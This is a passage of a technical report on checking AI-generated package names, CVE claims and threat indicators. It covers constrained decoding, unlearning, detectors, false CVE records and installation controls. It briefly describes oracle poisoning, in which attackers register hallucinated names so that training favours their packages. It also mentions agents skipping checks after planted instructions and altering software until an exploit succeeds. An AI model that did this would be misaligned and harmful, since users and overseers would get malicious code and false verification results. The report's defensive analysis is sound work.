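Invented package names are the easiest identifiers to prevent or catch, because a registry can supply a complete list of valid names. Developers can check a model's output against that list, either as the model writes or after it finishes, or use the list to retrain the model. No such list exists for claims about vulnerabilities or attackers, so defences have to compare each claim with a record or with the software itself.

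### Restricting the next token

Liu and colleagues built PackMonitor, which stops a model from completing an install command with an unregistered package name. Before a model writes each token, or piece of text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score that determines how likely that token is to come next. PackMonitor changes these scores in four steps:

1. A parser follows the output and does nothing until the model writes `pip install` in a code block.
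2. PackMonitor then compares the letters of the package name so far with a list of PyPI's packages, which had 706,618 names at the time.
3. For each possible next token, it works out whether the result could still become a name on the list. If not, it sets the token's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.
4. It lets the model end the name, with a space or a new line, only when the letters form a complete name on the list.

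Suppose the list contained only `flask`, `flask-login` and `requests`. After `pip install flask`, the model could end the name or add a hyphen. After `flask-`, it could only complete the name as `flask-login`, even if it gave `flask-database` a much higher probability.

Searching 700,000 names at every step would be slow, so PackMonitor turns the list into a map of which letters can follow which. Building the map takes about 4.4 seconds, but loading a saved copy takes under 0.1 seconds.

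The team tested five open models from 2023 and 2024, each with about seven or eight billion parameters, on 1,000 rounds of the fuzzing method HFuzzer. The models invented between 3.3% and 8.4% of the package names without protection, and none with PackMonitor. Two common alternatives were much less effective. Adding retrieved package names to the prompt cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate from 8.4% to 5.8% but slightly raised Qwen2.5-Coder's. Asking the models to check their own answers lowered the rate for all five, but the best of them still invented 2% of its package names.

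The zero follows from the design, because PackMonitor permits only names on the PyPI list and the test counts every name on PyPI as real. It confirms that the software works as intended. The results on side effects are more informative. Answers took 7 to 28% longer to generate. Liu and colleagues put the largest delay at 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, but they measured a delay of 0.58 seconds for CodeLlama, from 2.43 to 3.01 seconds. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, did not change for any model. That is unsurprising, since PackMonitor would seldom have intervened in solutions that rarely include an install command.

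PackMonitor needs access to the model's scores, so it suits companies that run a model themselves, while a customer who receives only finished text can't add it. The tests covered only names after `pip install`, not those in requirements files, build scripts or the work of coding agents. The list also needs regular updates, because the model can't recommend a package newer than the list.

### A listed name can still be the wrong one

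PackMonitor guarantees that a name is on the list, but it has no information about what the user needs. For example, a model may start to write `google-protobuf` when the correct package is `protobuf`. PackMonitor blocks the invented name only after the model has written `google-`. It doesn't go back, so the model has to finish with a registered name that starts with `google-`.

The restriction can therefore turn a nonexistent identifier into a real one for the wrong thing. This may be worse for the user, because an unregistered name produces an error message while the wrong package installs normally. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a valid package may still not work in a given program, but they did not measure how often the models chose a suitable one. CodeLlama recommended 1,514 packages with PackMonitor and 1,004 without it, but the results do not show whether the additional packages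 were useful.

The public list also includes any malicious packages that attackers have registered. Liu and colleagues say PackMonitor can instead use a company's own list of approved packages, which can reduce this risk. Developers would then have to wait for approval before the model could recommend a new package.

### Retraining with the registry as judge

Retraining changes the model itself, so it needs no extra software when the model is in use. The 2024 baseline study tested the simplest version, fine-tuning two models on answers without invented packages. DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented package names fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on the HumanEval coding benchmark also fell, from 72.6% to 45.7%. CodeLlama still invented 10.3% of its package names, and its HumanEval score fell from 18.3% to 4.3%.

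Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to avoid this damage with a method they call adaptive unlearning. The model answers programming prompts, and a program looks up each package the model names in a saved copy of the PyPI list. Training then makes the tokens of registered names more likely and those of unregistered names less likely, while keeping all other tokens close to what the model would have written before. Without the constraint on other tokens, the model's coding got much worse and it sometimes wrote without stopping.

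When a prompt no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and training continues on the new version. The rewording is meant to stop the model from learning the right answer to only one exact question. Without it, the rate of invented names stayed above 10%.

| Model | Invented names, before | After | Coding score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 7B | 21.2% | 2.6% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
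| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 16B | 27.8% | 6.1% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

The researchers trained the model on 20 prompts, chosen because they produced many invented names, and tested it on 40 ChatGPT rewordings of the same tasks. The improvement held when the prompts were reworded, but this test doesn't show whether the model invents fewer names for tasks it wasn't trained on.

The change was also less confined to package names than the researchers suggest. They measured how far the model's output probabilities had moved from the original. For the 7B model, the shift was 1.42 for package recommendations, 0.99 for general instructions and 0.08 for code. They cite the package and code figures as evidence of a targeted edit. The coding scores don't measure whether the answers to general instructions got better or worse.

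One of the paper's examples shows a weakness of checking package names against the registry. When asked about a web framework, the model at first recommended the unregistered names `wsgi` and `asgi`. After training, it recommended `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` with near certainty. The lookup counts `wsgiref` as valid, but that module comes with Python and nobody needs to install it.

### When an attacker registers the name first

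Spracklen and colleagues warn that an attacker can corrupt the labels used in training, an attack they call oracle poisoning. Suppose a model often invents `fastapi-polars`, and an attacker registers that name before the developers save their copy of the PyPI list. The lookup then labels the name as valid, and training makes the model more likely to recommend the attacker's package without anything in the process signaling an error.

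The researchers did not test this attack. Churilov found that people register only about 1% of invented names within six months, so few labels would be wrong by chance. But an attacker could choose which names to register, and would gain most from those that many models invent. A model trained on the poisoned labels could also keep recommending the malicious package after its removal from PyPI.

Spracklen and colleagues recommend checking the saved list for malicious registrations before training. That requires someone to separate harmful packages from legitimate new ones, which the lookup was supposed to make unnecessary. An older list would leave out recent malicious packages, but it would also teach the model that legitimate new packages do not exist.

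### Existence checks err in both directions

A check on the finished answer works with any model, including one that a company can use only over the internet. The simplest version looks up every name in the registry. Whether its verdict is right can depend on where in the code the name appears:

| Code | Is the name on PyPI? | Is the code right? |
|---|---|---|
| `import cv2` | No | Yes, it loads the image-processing package `opencv-python` |
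| `pip install cv2` | No | No |
| `import tabula` | Yes | Yes, it loads the PDF tool `tabula-py` |
| `pip install tabula` | Yes | No, it installs a different package |

A lookup that doesn't distinguish import names from install names would raise a false alarm on the first line and miss the error in the last. A table of import names prevents the false alarm. The `tabula` error is harder to catch, because doing so requires information that the user wanted to read PDF files.

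### A second layer for registered names

The detector that Raj and Sahu used in their bait experiments adds a second layer to catch such cases. It first looks up each name on PyPI. If the name is missing, the detector checks a table of 24 import names, such as `cv2`, before labeling it invented. If the name exists, a classifier assesses whether the package looks suspicious. The classifier uses eight features of the name, such as its length and similarity to popular packages, along with the package's number of maintainers and whether it links to GitHub.

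When the detector flags a package, the system reruns the prompt at a higher temperature. If that also fails, it sends the prompt to a larger model. Of the 300 prompts, 228 (76%) produced an accepted answer: 186 at the first attempt, 28 after a retry and 14 after the switch to the larger model.

Only the detector checked the answers for invented names, so the 76% is the share of prompts that ended with no flag from it. That figure counts suspicious packages the detector missed as successes and correct names it flagged as failures. About a third of the prompts were adversarial, so ordinary requests would probably pass more often. Raj and Sahu present the result as a large improvement on an unprotected failure rate of 79%, but that rate came from the faulty first version of their detector.

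A security precaution caused many of the false alarms. The detector checks its table of import names only when a name is missing from PyPI. If it always checked the table, an attacker could register `cv2` on PyPI and the detector would accept the malicious package. But `pil` is registered on PyPI, so the detector skipped the table entry that links it to Pillow and flagged the name. Churilov's rule avoids this by accepting a known import name unless it also appears in an install command. That is safe as long as no tool automatically turns import lines into install commands.

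The number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link account for 82% of the classifier's decisions. A one-line rule that flags only packages with no maintainers and no GitHub link performed as well as the classifier's 400 decision trees, although the test sets contained just 2 to 12 invented names per model. PyPI's public interface does not normally reveal the number of maintainers, so in live use the rule may have to rely on the GitHub link alone. An attacker can add a link in a minute, a case Raj and Sahu did not test, and a small, legitimate project may not have one.

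### Probabilities instead of verdicts

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes a detector that estimates, for each suspicious package name, the probability that it is hallucinated or that an attacker registered it. A company can choose its own limits, for example blocking names above 90% and sending the rest above 20% to a reviewer.

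The detector starts a name missing from PyPI at 98%, or at 99% if the name is one character different from a real package's. A recently registered package gets 25 to 40% if it has only one release, no listed author or almost no description. The researchers chose these lower figures by judgement and designed the detector to revise them as reviewers confirm or reject its alarms.

They tested it on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. Two thirds came from BigCodeBench, a set of realistic programming tasks, and the rest from prompts that asked for obscure or invented libraries by name. At a limit of 50%, 95.6% of the lookup-only version's alarms were correct, and it caught 88.1% of the code with invented names.

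These figures are weak evidence of how well the detector would find attacks, because the researchers also used a PyPI lookup to decide which names were invented. A plain lookup therefore scores 100% automatically. The version that adds probabilities did worse than the plain lookup, missing about 29 of 244 cases and raising about ten false alarms. Hillah and colleagues attribute the difference to names that received a probability below the limit, which could explain the misses but not the false alarms.

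The rules for recent packages added ten alarms, all for two real packages that the prompts had requested by name. Both were new and listed no author, but the researchers do not claim that either is malicious. Each was given a probability of 30%, so both would pass a 50% limit. The test therefore shows that the detector can flag a registered package, but not that it can recognise a harmful one.

The most useful result may be that, on realistic tasks, the models invented no package names across 1,134 pieces of code once the researchers accounted for import names such as `cv2` and `dateutil`. Churilov's rates of 3.6 to 5.0% come from different prompts, many built around less well-known packages. How often a detector encounters an invented name therefore depends heavily on what its users ask for.

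### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

The frequency of invented names also determines how far a user can trust an alarm. Suppose 4% of package mentions are invented, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of real names. Among 1,000 mentions, it would catch 38 of the 40 invented names and flag 48 of the 960 real ones. Only 38 of its 86 alarms, or about 44%, would be right.

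In general, if *p* is the share of names that are invented, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of real names it flags by mistake, the share of correct alarms is:

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same detector does much worse where invented names are rarer:

| Invented share of mentions | Correct alarms per 100,000 mentions | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
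|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3,800 | 4,800 | 44% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few invented names. If 4% of names are invented, a detector that flags only 0.5% of real names would be right in 89% of its alarms. A detector that catches every invented name but flags 5% of real ones would be right in only 45%.

A plain lookup raises few false alarms on install commands, because a name missing from the registry can't be the right one to install from it. False alarms are a greater problem for a second layer that checks only names that exist. By a rough estimate from Churilov's registration data, about one package mention in 2,300 is an invented name that somebody registers within six months. Per 100,000 mentions, a classifier with the same error rates would catch about 41 of these names and flag about 4,800 real packages,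 so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would be for a registered invented name.

Alarms about real but unsuitable packages such as `tabula` would improve that share. Even so, programmers would soon ignore a detector that interrupts them over every new or sparsely documented package.

### Outside databases in threat intelligence

Chen and colleagues tested a system that checks threat reports against outside sources. Their Threat Research Agent searches the web for further articles on an incident, selects the useful ones and drafts a report. It then checks technical details against databases such as VirusTotal, which collects antivirus verdicts on files and web addresses. Analysts correct the drafts, and the team uses the analysts' feedback to revise the prompts.

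| Model | IoC precision, alone | With the system | Technique precision, alone | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 85% | 28% | 31% |
| o3-mini | 85% | 89% | 35% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 88% | 90% | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 69% | 75% | 18% | 21% |

Chen and colleagues write that precision for indicators of compromise rose by 26 percentage points, but their table shows gains of about two to five. GPT-4o also took almost four times as long to extract the indicators. All four models found slightly fewer correct ATT&CK techniques than before, so part of the gain in precision may come from more cautious answers.

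The experiment compares the whole system with a model alone, so it can't show how much VirusTotal contributed. VirusTotal probably helps more with some types of identifier than others. It can show that a supposedly malicious address belongs to a well-known company, but it is less useful for a hash it has no record of, and it can't determine which ATT&CK technique a paragraph describes.

### Looking up CVE records

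A CVE ID should be ideal for grounding because it points to exactly one record. Borah, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, showed that how a system searches for that record matters a great deal. They asked the small model Llama 3 8B whether each of 466 statements about vulnerabilities, mostly from 2024, was true.

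| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No record | 59.2% |
| Results of a search by similar meaning | 57.6% |
| Results of a search by meaning and keywords | 62.5% |
| The same, with priority for the exact CVE ID | 72.7% |
| The right record, prepared by hand | 82.8% |

Without a record, the model labeled every statement false, so the 59.2% is the share of false statements. Ordinary retrieval did slightly worse. A search by meaning looks for similar text, and thousands of CVE records use nearly the same words. Only the exact CVE number reliably identifies a record, and such a search gives it little weight.

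Even with the right record, the model was wrong about one statement in six. In one typical error with the automatic search, the model misjudged a statement that CVE-2024-5022 affected Firefox for iOS, even though the first search result named Focus, a different Mozilla browser. Newer models would probably read the record more carefully, but they would still depend on the search to find it.

The task is much harder when the text contains no CVE ID. *HackerSignal* (2026) tested this with 1,964 hacker forum posts that each cited a CVE. It hid the IDs and had search models look for the right record among 340,536 NVD descriptions. The results were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right record always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The best model scored 0.078, compared with 0.711 for the best system on queries from more structured sources. Forum posts rarely repeat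 the official wording, and about 30% of those in the test were largely in Cyrillic script.

A model that receives the right record may also have learned an older or different account of the same vulnerability. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026) presents a retrieval method for handling such conflicts and reports better accuracy than with ordinary retrieval or no retrieval. Following the record is usually sensible because it is more likely to be current, but the model's accuracy then depends more on the quality of the database.

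### Grounding in a false record

A grounded model repeats whatever the database contains, including false records. On 29 July 2026, the official record for CVE-2026-51302 described a critical flaw in SQLite that did not exist. A grounded model asked about it that day could have found the record, repeated the description and cited the source correctly.

Tests of grounding usually can't detect this kind of error, because they treat the database as correct. Borah and colleagues, for example, would have marked a faithful summary of the SQLite record as right. Checking a second database helps only if its information comes from an independent source, and most databases that listed the SQLite flaws had copied the same record.

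Less dramatic errors are likely to be more common. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) examines the labels NVD uses to classify the weakness behind each vulnerability. A label can be a valid catalogue entry and still describe the wrong weakness, so the paper compares each label with evidence about the flaw. It also cites earlier work that found problems with NVD's dates, affected products and severity scores. A model that copies an incorrect field will reproduce the mistake, and a citation to NVD may make readers less likely to question it.

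Grounding still removes many errors, since most records are more accurate than a model's memory. It also makes the remaining errors easier to trace, because when MITRE rejects a record, an organisation can search for every answer that cited it. This is impossible if the model wrote from memory.

### Reproducing the vulnerability

The strongest test of a claimed vulnerability is to trigger it. The tester builds the official release named in the report and runs the proof of concept in an isolated environment, since the code may itself be malicious, to see whether the predicted effect occurs. If a fix exists, the tester repeats the run on the fixed version, where the effect should disappear.

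The tester has to produce the evidence independently. The false HTTP/3 report to curl included a crash trace, but also a modified server, so the trace proved nothing about curl as users run it. The predicted effect must also cross a security boundary, and the effects of many of the false React2Shell exploits did not.

Even when a run succeeds, the report may explain the flaw incorrectly. *Beyond True or False* (2026) used 228 code samples to test models that look for vulnerabilities, and compared each model's explanation with a cause that human experts had verified. An answer counted as a miss if the model correctly called the code vulnerable but blamed the wrong variable or a missing check elsewhere. This matters because a fix for the wrong cause can leave the real flaw open.

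Reproducing a reported vulnerability takes much more work than looking up an identifier. The tester may need an old compiler, a particular operating system or a whole network of services, and has to understand the report well enough to notice when a test never reaches the relevant code. Three of the six SQLite proofs of concept that JFrog ran never reached it. Coding agents can do some of this work, but an agent told to make an exploit succeed might change the software or its settings until the exploit works.

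Testers cannot always reproduce a real flaw. A bug may appear only when two operations happen with precise timing, or on certain hardware. The affected product may be expensive or run only on its maker's servers. The reporter may have found the flaw by reading the code and never written an exploit. A failed attempt to reproduce a flaw is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one.

Suppose a project receives 100 reports and 15 describe real vulnerabilities, about the share that curl has confirmed in its better periods. If the team reproduces 12 of the 15, and one false report also produces a misleading crash, then 12 of the 13 successful runs are genuine. Only three of the 87 reports that fail are real. Discarding all 87 would save the team a great deal of work, but it would also lose a fifth of the real vulnerabilities, possibly including the most serious.

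When a report fails, the tester can sometimes resolve the claim by reading the code. If the described sequence of events can't occur in any affected version, as with the SQLite function that frees no memory, the tester can reject the claim without an exploit. If the sequence is possible but nobody can trigger it, the claim remains unresolved.

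## What should be verified before an agent acts

CNAs work under written rules about evidence, but the people and agents who act on CVE records mostly do not. For package names, indicators of compromise and ATT&CK technique IDs, there is little more than advice.

### What the CVE Program requires

A new version of the CVE Program's CNA rules took effect on 25 August 2026, about four weeks after MITRE published the false SQLite records. The program's list of changes includes nothing on evidence or contacting suppliers, so the low standard of evidence still applies and a CNA of last resort still does not have to tell the supplier.

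The rules give suppliers more say if they belong to the programme. If a supplier that is a CNA decides that an unpublished report describes no vulnerability, it is up to the requester to dispute that decision. A supplier outside the programme, such as SQLite, may not learn of the claim until the record appears, and then has to start the dispute itself. A CNA can mark a contested record as "disputed", and members of the programme must show that label wherever they display the record, so an agent should look for it as well as for "rejected".

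The CVE Board, which approves the rules, did not visibly react to the SQLite case in August. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 5 August don't mention the records in the agenda or action items, and the CVE Program's minutes for 19 August don't mention them either. Minutes are only summaries, and Microsoft's Copilot wrote the first draft of those for 19 August, so members may have discussed the case without it being recorded. The new rules were also ready for a vote by 5 August, which left little time to add anything. On 19 August, the Board decided to set up a small group on AI-found flaws to look at scope, duplicates, credit and "related concerns".

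### Planned changes

MITRE plans three improvements to its own intake for the second half of 2026. It wants to verify that a request comes from the supplier's domain, so that it can pass on suppliers' information faster. It also wants to collect better data with the initial request and give its staff triage tools. Domain verification would distinguish SQLite's developers from a stranger with a new GitHub account, but it would not confirm that the flaw exists. Asking for more data may achieve less, because a language model can fill in a long form as easily as a short one.

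The strictest requirements apply to companies that build leading AI models. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, such a company can become a CNA for flaws that its AI finds in other people's software, initially for six months. It must supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding and identify the product by its repository or download. If the supplier is a CNA, the company may not assign an ID. Otherwise, it must contact the supplier and wait 72 hours in case the supplier prefers a different CNA. These terms would probably have stopped the SQLite fabrications, but they bind only the participants, and anyone else can still go to MITRE, which asks for much less.

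The CVE Program held an online forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery on 30 July, the day before MITRE rejected the SQLite records. Speakers wanted reports to include proofs of concept, tests and proposed patches (CVE Program, 2026). Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented MINT, a triage system under development. It checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist in the project, then prepares a summary for a person to judge. The same check would have exposed some of the SQLite records. Participants reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

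In September CISA published a framework for a "Quality Era" of CVE data. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four areas as governance, participation, infrastructure and the content of records. The framework sets no targets or deadlines, but possible measures include the share of records that meet quality criteria and how often records need correcting after publication. Both measures could miss fabrications, because a false record can be complete and a CVE Numbering Authority that never corrects its mistakes has a correction rate of zero.

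*CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes critics who raise different objections. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck says many of the proposed measures could be published today. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, says the plan does nothing about the growing share of records without a machine-readable product identifier. Better identifiers would help scanners find real flaws, but they would also have let scanners match the false SQLite records sooner.

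In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD. TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database* reports that it asked which tasks AI could take over, which need human review, and what safeguards AI-written fixes require. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, the response from the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek propose four structural changes to rebuild the CVE ecosystem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* calls for more inclusive and transparent governance, and for other countries to share costs that the US government has borne alone. More money could pay for verification, but a new governance structure would still need to require that somebody check the claims.

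### Guidance on packages

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describes how attackers register package names that models have invented in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. It recommends human oversight and automatic validation of important output. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) suggests instructing coding assistants not to add hallucinated dependencies. This instruction is easy to add, but a model that could follow it reliably would rarely invent packages even without it.

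npm and PyPI refuse some new names that are nearly identical to existing ones. This stops some typosquatting but misses most invented names.

### Who should do the checking?

If a CNA checks claims before publication, a false one needs to be refuted only once to protect every reader. But the CNA may know little about the product, and checking delays honest reporters. Daniel Larson of CISA told the July forum that CNAs of last resort depend on suppliers' expertise, and that overloaded suppliers may not answer in time. A CNA therefore can't treat a supplier's silence as confirmation. Spending two hours on each of 100,000 CVEs a year would also take about 110 full-time staff.

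If organisations check claims only when they are about to act, they repeat each other's work, and many have nobody who can read the code. A rough calculation shows when it is cheaper for the CNA to check. Suppose a check takes the CNA *c* hours, a share *q* of claims is false, and each false record wastes *d* hours at each of *n* organisations. Checking at the source saves time overall if:

*c* < *q* × *n* × *d*

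If a check takes two hours, 1% of claims are false and each false claim wastes 15 minutes at every organisation that acts on it, the CNA's check saves time on average once more than 800 organisations would act on the record. SQLite is far above that threshold, and a plug-in with 50 users is below it. These inputs are only illustrative, and the formula leaves out the harm from a delayed warning or a bad fix, but it suggests that CNAs should check claims about widely used software more thoroughly. MITRE already reasons this way about severity scores and weakness types, which it may reconsider adding if the affected software proves to be widely used.

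Maintainers often end up doing the verification instead. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that Anthropic's OSS Scanner shifts validation to them. Of the 37,966 findings Anthropic had reported by November, 1,654 were marked as duplicates, 419 had been withdrawn and 217 were marked as fixed. Most of the other findings are not yet public, so the low number of fixes doesn't mean those findings are false.

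Some companies prefer to fix reported flaws without checking them first. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the forum that deciding whether a flaw is exploitable can take engineers longer than fixing it. About 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes, although people still reviewed them. This is a good argument for fixing real bugs first, but a flaw that doesn't exist has no correct fix. Fixing first is fairly safe if it means installing the supplier's latest release, but much less safe if an agent writes new code.

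A project can gain control over its CVE IDs by becoming a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), which Hipp declined to do for SQLite because of the process involved. Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, calls the role "low maintenance". curl has published 57 CVEs as a CNA and gets each new number with a single automated request. But curl already had a security team and a process for assessing reports, and a project without them would take on much more work. Being a CNA also lets suppliers judge their own flaws, although MITRE can assign an ID if a requester successfully disputes a refusal.

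The US government is also promoting Gold Eagle, a central clearing house. Experts cited in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) think its promises are overblown but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

CNAs and the organisations that run the software probably have to divide the work of verification. A CNA can look up the cited code and contact the supplier for every request, and reserve full reproduction for serious claims about widely used software. Only the organisation that runs the software can tell whether it has the affected version and whether an attacker could reach it.

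### Should every request include a working exploit?

At the forum, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA argued that researchers should confirm their findings and provide a credible proof of concept before submitting them. This would discourage people who forward a chatbot's answer without testing it. But all six SQLite advisories that JFrog tested already contained a proof of concept, so requiring one would have stopped none of them. Somebody also has to run the code on the official software and check whether it demonstrates the reported flaw. A strict requirement would also exclude real flaws that testers can't reproduce.

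Publishing a PoC can help attackers before users have patched. A CNA could avoid this by accepting the PoC privately, because the rules require a public reference about the flaw but not public exploit code. The CNA would then have to protect a collection of unpublished exploits, which would be an obvious target. Secrecy may also delay attackers less than it used to, since participants in the forum reported that AI speeds up exploit development.

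It would be better to require reproducible evidence but accept it in several forms. A reporter could supply a proof of concept (PoC) that works on an official release, a path through the code with function names and line numbers from a named version, or the supplier's confirmation. A code path suits flaws that are hard to trigger, and a reader can check it without running dangerous code. But it is of little use for closed-source products, so an outsider would need a PoC or the supplier's help.

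### What to check for each identifier

An agent can ask the same questions about every identifier, but it has to look for the answers in different places.

| Identifier | Authoritative source | Does it exist? | Does the record match the claim? | Does it matter here? | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package name | The registry that the install command uses | Look up the exact name and version | The intended project's own documentation gives this install name | The project needs it, and company policy allows it | Version, file hash, approval |
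| CVE ID | The CVE List | The record is published and neither rejected nor disputed | Product, version and type of flaw agree | The affected version is installed and an attacker could reach it | Copy of the record, list of affected machines |
| Advisory | The supplier's site and the source code | The cited functions, lines and patch exist | The described sequence of events is possible | The vulnerable feature is in use | Code version, search results, test log |
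| IoC | The original report, then a malware or network database | The exact string appears in the report | The report identifies it as malicious, not just as mentioned | Local logs or files contain it, and no needed service uses it | The passage, database result, log entries |
| Technique ID | The edition of ATT&CK that the report uses | The ID is in that edition | The official name and description fit the behaviour | Local logs show the behaviour | The passage, ATT&CK version, log entries |

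A failed lookup is enough to reject a package name, but it doesn't show that a CVE ID or file hash is fabricated, because either may be too new to appear in a public database.

The agent should also log when it looked up a CVE record. Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, reports that MITRE plans to retire the system that causes the errors in 2027. Until then, an organisation needs its own timestamps and its own copy of the record to reconstruct what it knew when it made a decision.

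Ordinary software, not the model, should run the lookups and block the action if one fails. Agents sometimes skip a search when it is optional, and a planted instruction could make an agent skip any check it controls. Comparing a record with a claim is harder to automate. A second model can help, but it may misread even the right record.

### Controls on installation

A company can keep an allowlist of approved packages and enforce it by making every install go through its own package server, which holds only those packages. This blocks invented names whether or not an attacker has registered them. It also blocks legitimate new packages until somebody reviews them, and developers may look for ways around it if reviews are slow. An approved package can still turn malicious in a later update, so the company should approve exact versions and record their hashes.

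A minimum package age gives researchers time to find malware before anyone installs it. Some package managers, including pnpm and uv, can ignore releases newer than a chosen age. A one-week minimum would probably have blocked most of the npm packages in the August 2026 campaign, because security companies spotted it quickly. It might not have blocked `unused-imports`, because the PhantomRaven campaign began in August 2025 and OSV listed the package as malware only that autumn.

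A minimum age requirement is a weaker defence against slopsquatting than against other attacks, because an attacker can register an invented name, publish something harmless and wait. If the requirement applies to each release, it delays a later malicious update, but a malicious first release will still pass once it is old enough if nobody notices it. The requirement also delays urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to make exceptions.

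Isolation limits the damage when other controls fail. The agent can install and first run a package in a container that has no passwords or access keys and can reach only the network addresses it needs. Blocking npm install scripts and Python build code helps, but it doesn't stop code that runs on import, so isolating only the installation isn't enough. PhantomRaven fetched its harmful code from outside npm, and a network restriction could have blocked that download.

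### Matching the checks to the action

The checks should depend on how easily the organisation can reverse the action. A wrong ticket wastes somebody's time, while installing a malicious package can send an access key to an attacker within seconds. The organisation can delete the package and replace the key, but it can't undo what the attacker did with the key in the meantime.

| Action | Can the organisation undo it? | What should come first |
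|---|---|---|
| Open a ticket | Yes | Exact lookup, with the claim labelled "unverified" |
| Add a rule that only raises alerts | Yes | Lookup and comparison with the original source |
| Install the supplier's update | Usually | The same, plus a check of the installed version |
| Block an address | Yes, but users may lose a service meanwhile | All the checks for an IoC, a list of addresses never to block, and an automatic expiry date |
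| Change code to fix a reported flaw | Easily before release, less so afterwards | Inspection of the code or a successful PoC, then human review |
| Install an unfamiliar package | Not fully | Allowlist or human approval, then isolation |
| Notify customers or name an attacker publicly | No | All relevant checks and a person's decision |

Waiting for verification can also be risky. Attackers exploited the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of its disclosure. If a serious claim concerns an exposed system, the organisation can restrict access to it while somebody checks the claim. This limits the risk if the flaw is real and is easy to reverse if it isn't, but it may interrupt a service people need.

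### Which steps have test results behind them?

Researchers have tested some of the lookups, but not the procedure as a whole.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Exact package lookup | Tests show that it removes unregistered names, but it cannot recognise malicious registered ones |
| Web search before fetching a repository | In one set of tests, 93.4% of addresses were correct with a search and 0.9% without |
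| Search by exact CVE ID | Raised one small model's accuracy from 62.5% to 72.7% |
| Outside databases for IoCs | Precision rose by about two to five percentage points, in a test of a larger system |
| Lookup of cited functions and lines | Worked in the SQLite case, but has no measured error rate |
| Comparison of a technique ID with its official name | Judgement, though it would catch a published error |
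| Contact with the supplier and a 72-hour wait | Judgement |
| Allowlist, minimum age and isolation | Judgement, based on how the attacks work |
| Stricter checks for less reversible actions | Judgement |

The web search figures may overstate the benefit of searching, because the agents chose when to search and may have done so more often for the easier requests. A good test of the whole procedure would give agents both real and fabricated items, then count the harmful actions the procedure prevented, the legitimate ones it blocked and the staff time it used.

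### CVE-2026-51302 on 28 July 2026

Suppose a company uses SQLite 3.41.0, and its agent reads the false record on the afternoon of 28 July, just after the 9.8 score appeared. The record passes three lookups that take seconds. The CVE List shows it as published and not rejected, the description matches the agent's ticket, and the company has the named version.

The missing product data and the link to an unknown repository are reasons for suspicion, but genuine records can have the same defects. The agent may therefore open a ticket, but needs to check the advisory before it changes any code. It downloads the official source for version 3.41.0 and searches for `exprComputeOperands`, which takes a few minutes. The function isn't there, so the agent stops and passes the ticket to a person.

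The reporter might have named the wrong version, so a programmer checks the latest release. `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg` exists there but frees no memory, which rules out the flaw as described. This check might take somebody who reads C half an hour. A company without such a person could ask its Linux supplier or SQLite's developers. That afternoon, Red Hat's bug tracker already contained Khartskhaev's refutations of two related records.

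The company can still install a newer SQLite release as routine maintenance, but it shouldn't describe that as the fix in the ticket. If the agent keeps checking the record, it will see MITRE's rejection on 31 July.

### An unfamiliar package from a coding agent

Suppose a coding agent is about to run `pip install fastapi-polars`. If nobody has registered the name, the lookup fails in about a second and the installation stops. The agent must not try similar names until one works, since that could lead it to an unrelated or malicious package. It should return to the task and look for a documented solution.

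Now suppose somebody registered the name three weeks ago, with a single release, no named author and a description that fits the task. The package passes the existence check and the one-week minimum age. The description proves little, because an attacker can write any description. But the package is not on the company's allowlist, and neither FastAPI's nor Polars' documentation mentions it, so the installation stops until a person has reviewed it.

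The reviewer may decide the project doesn't need the package, because a few lines of code can convert a Polars table into something FastAPI can return. Otherwise, the reviewer reads the source, approves one exact version and has the agent try it in a container without access keys.

For a small package, such a review might take ten minutes. If a project uses eight packages and the company has already approved six, reviewing the other two takes about 20 minutes, and later projects can reuse the approvals. Large packages take much longer, and few reviewers will read all of their code. Companies with these rules will also be slower to try new packages from honest developers.
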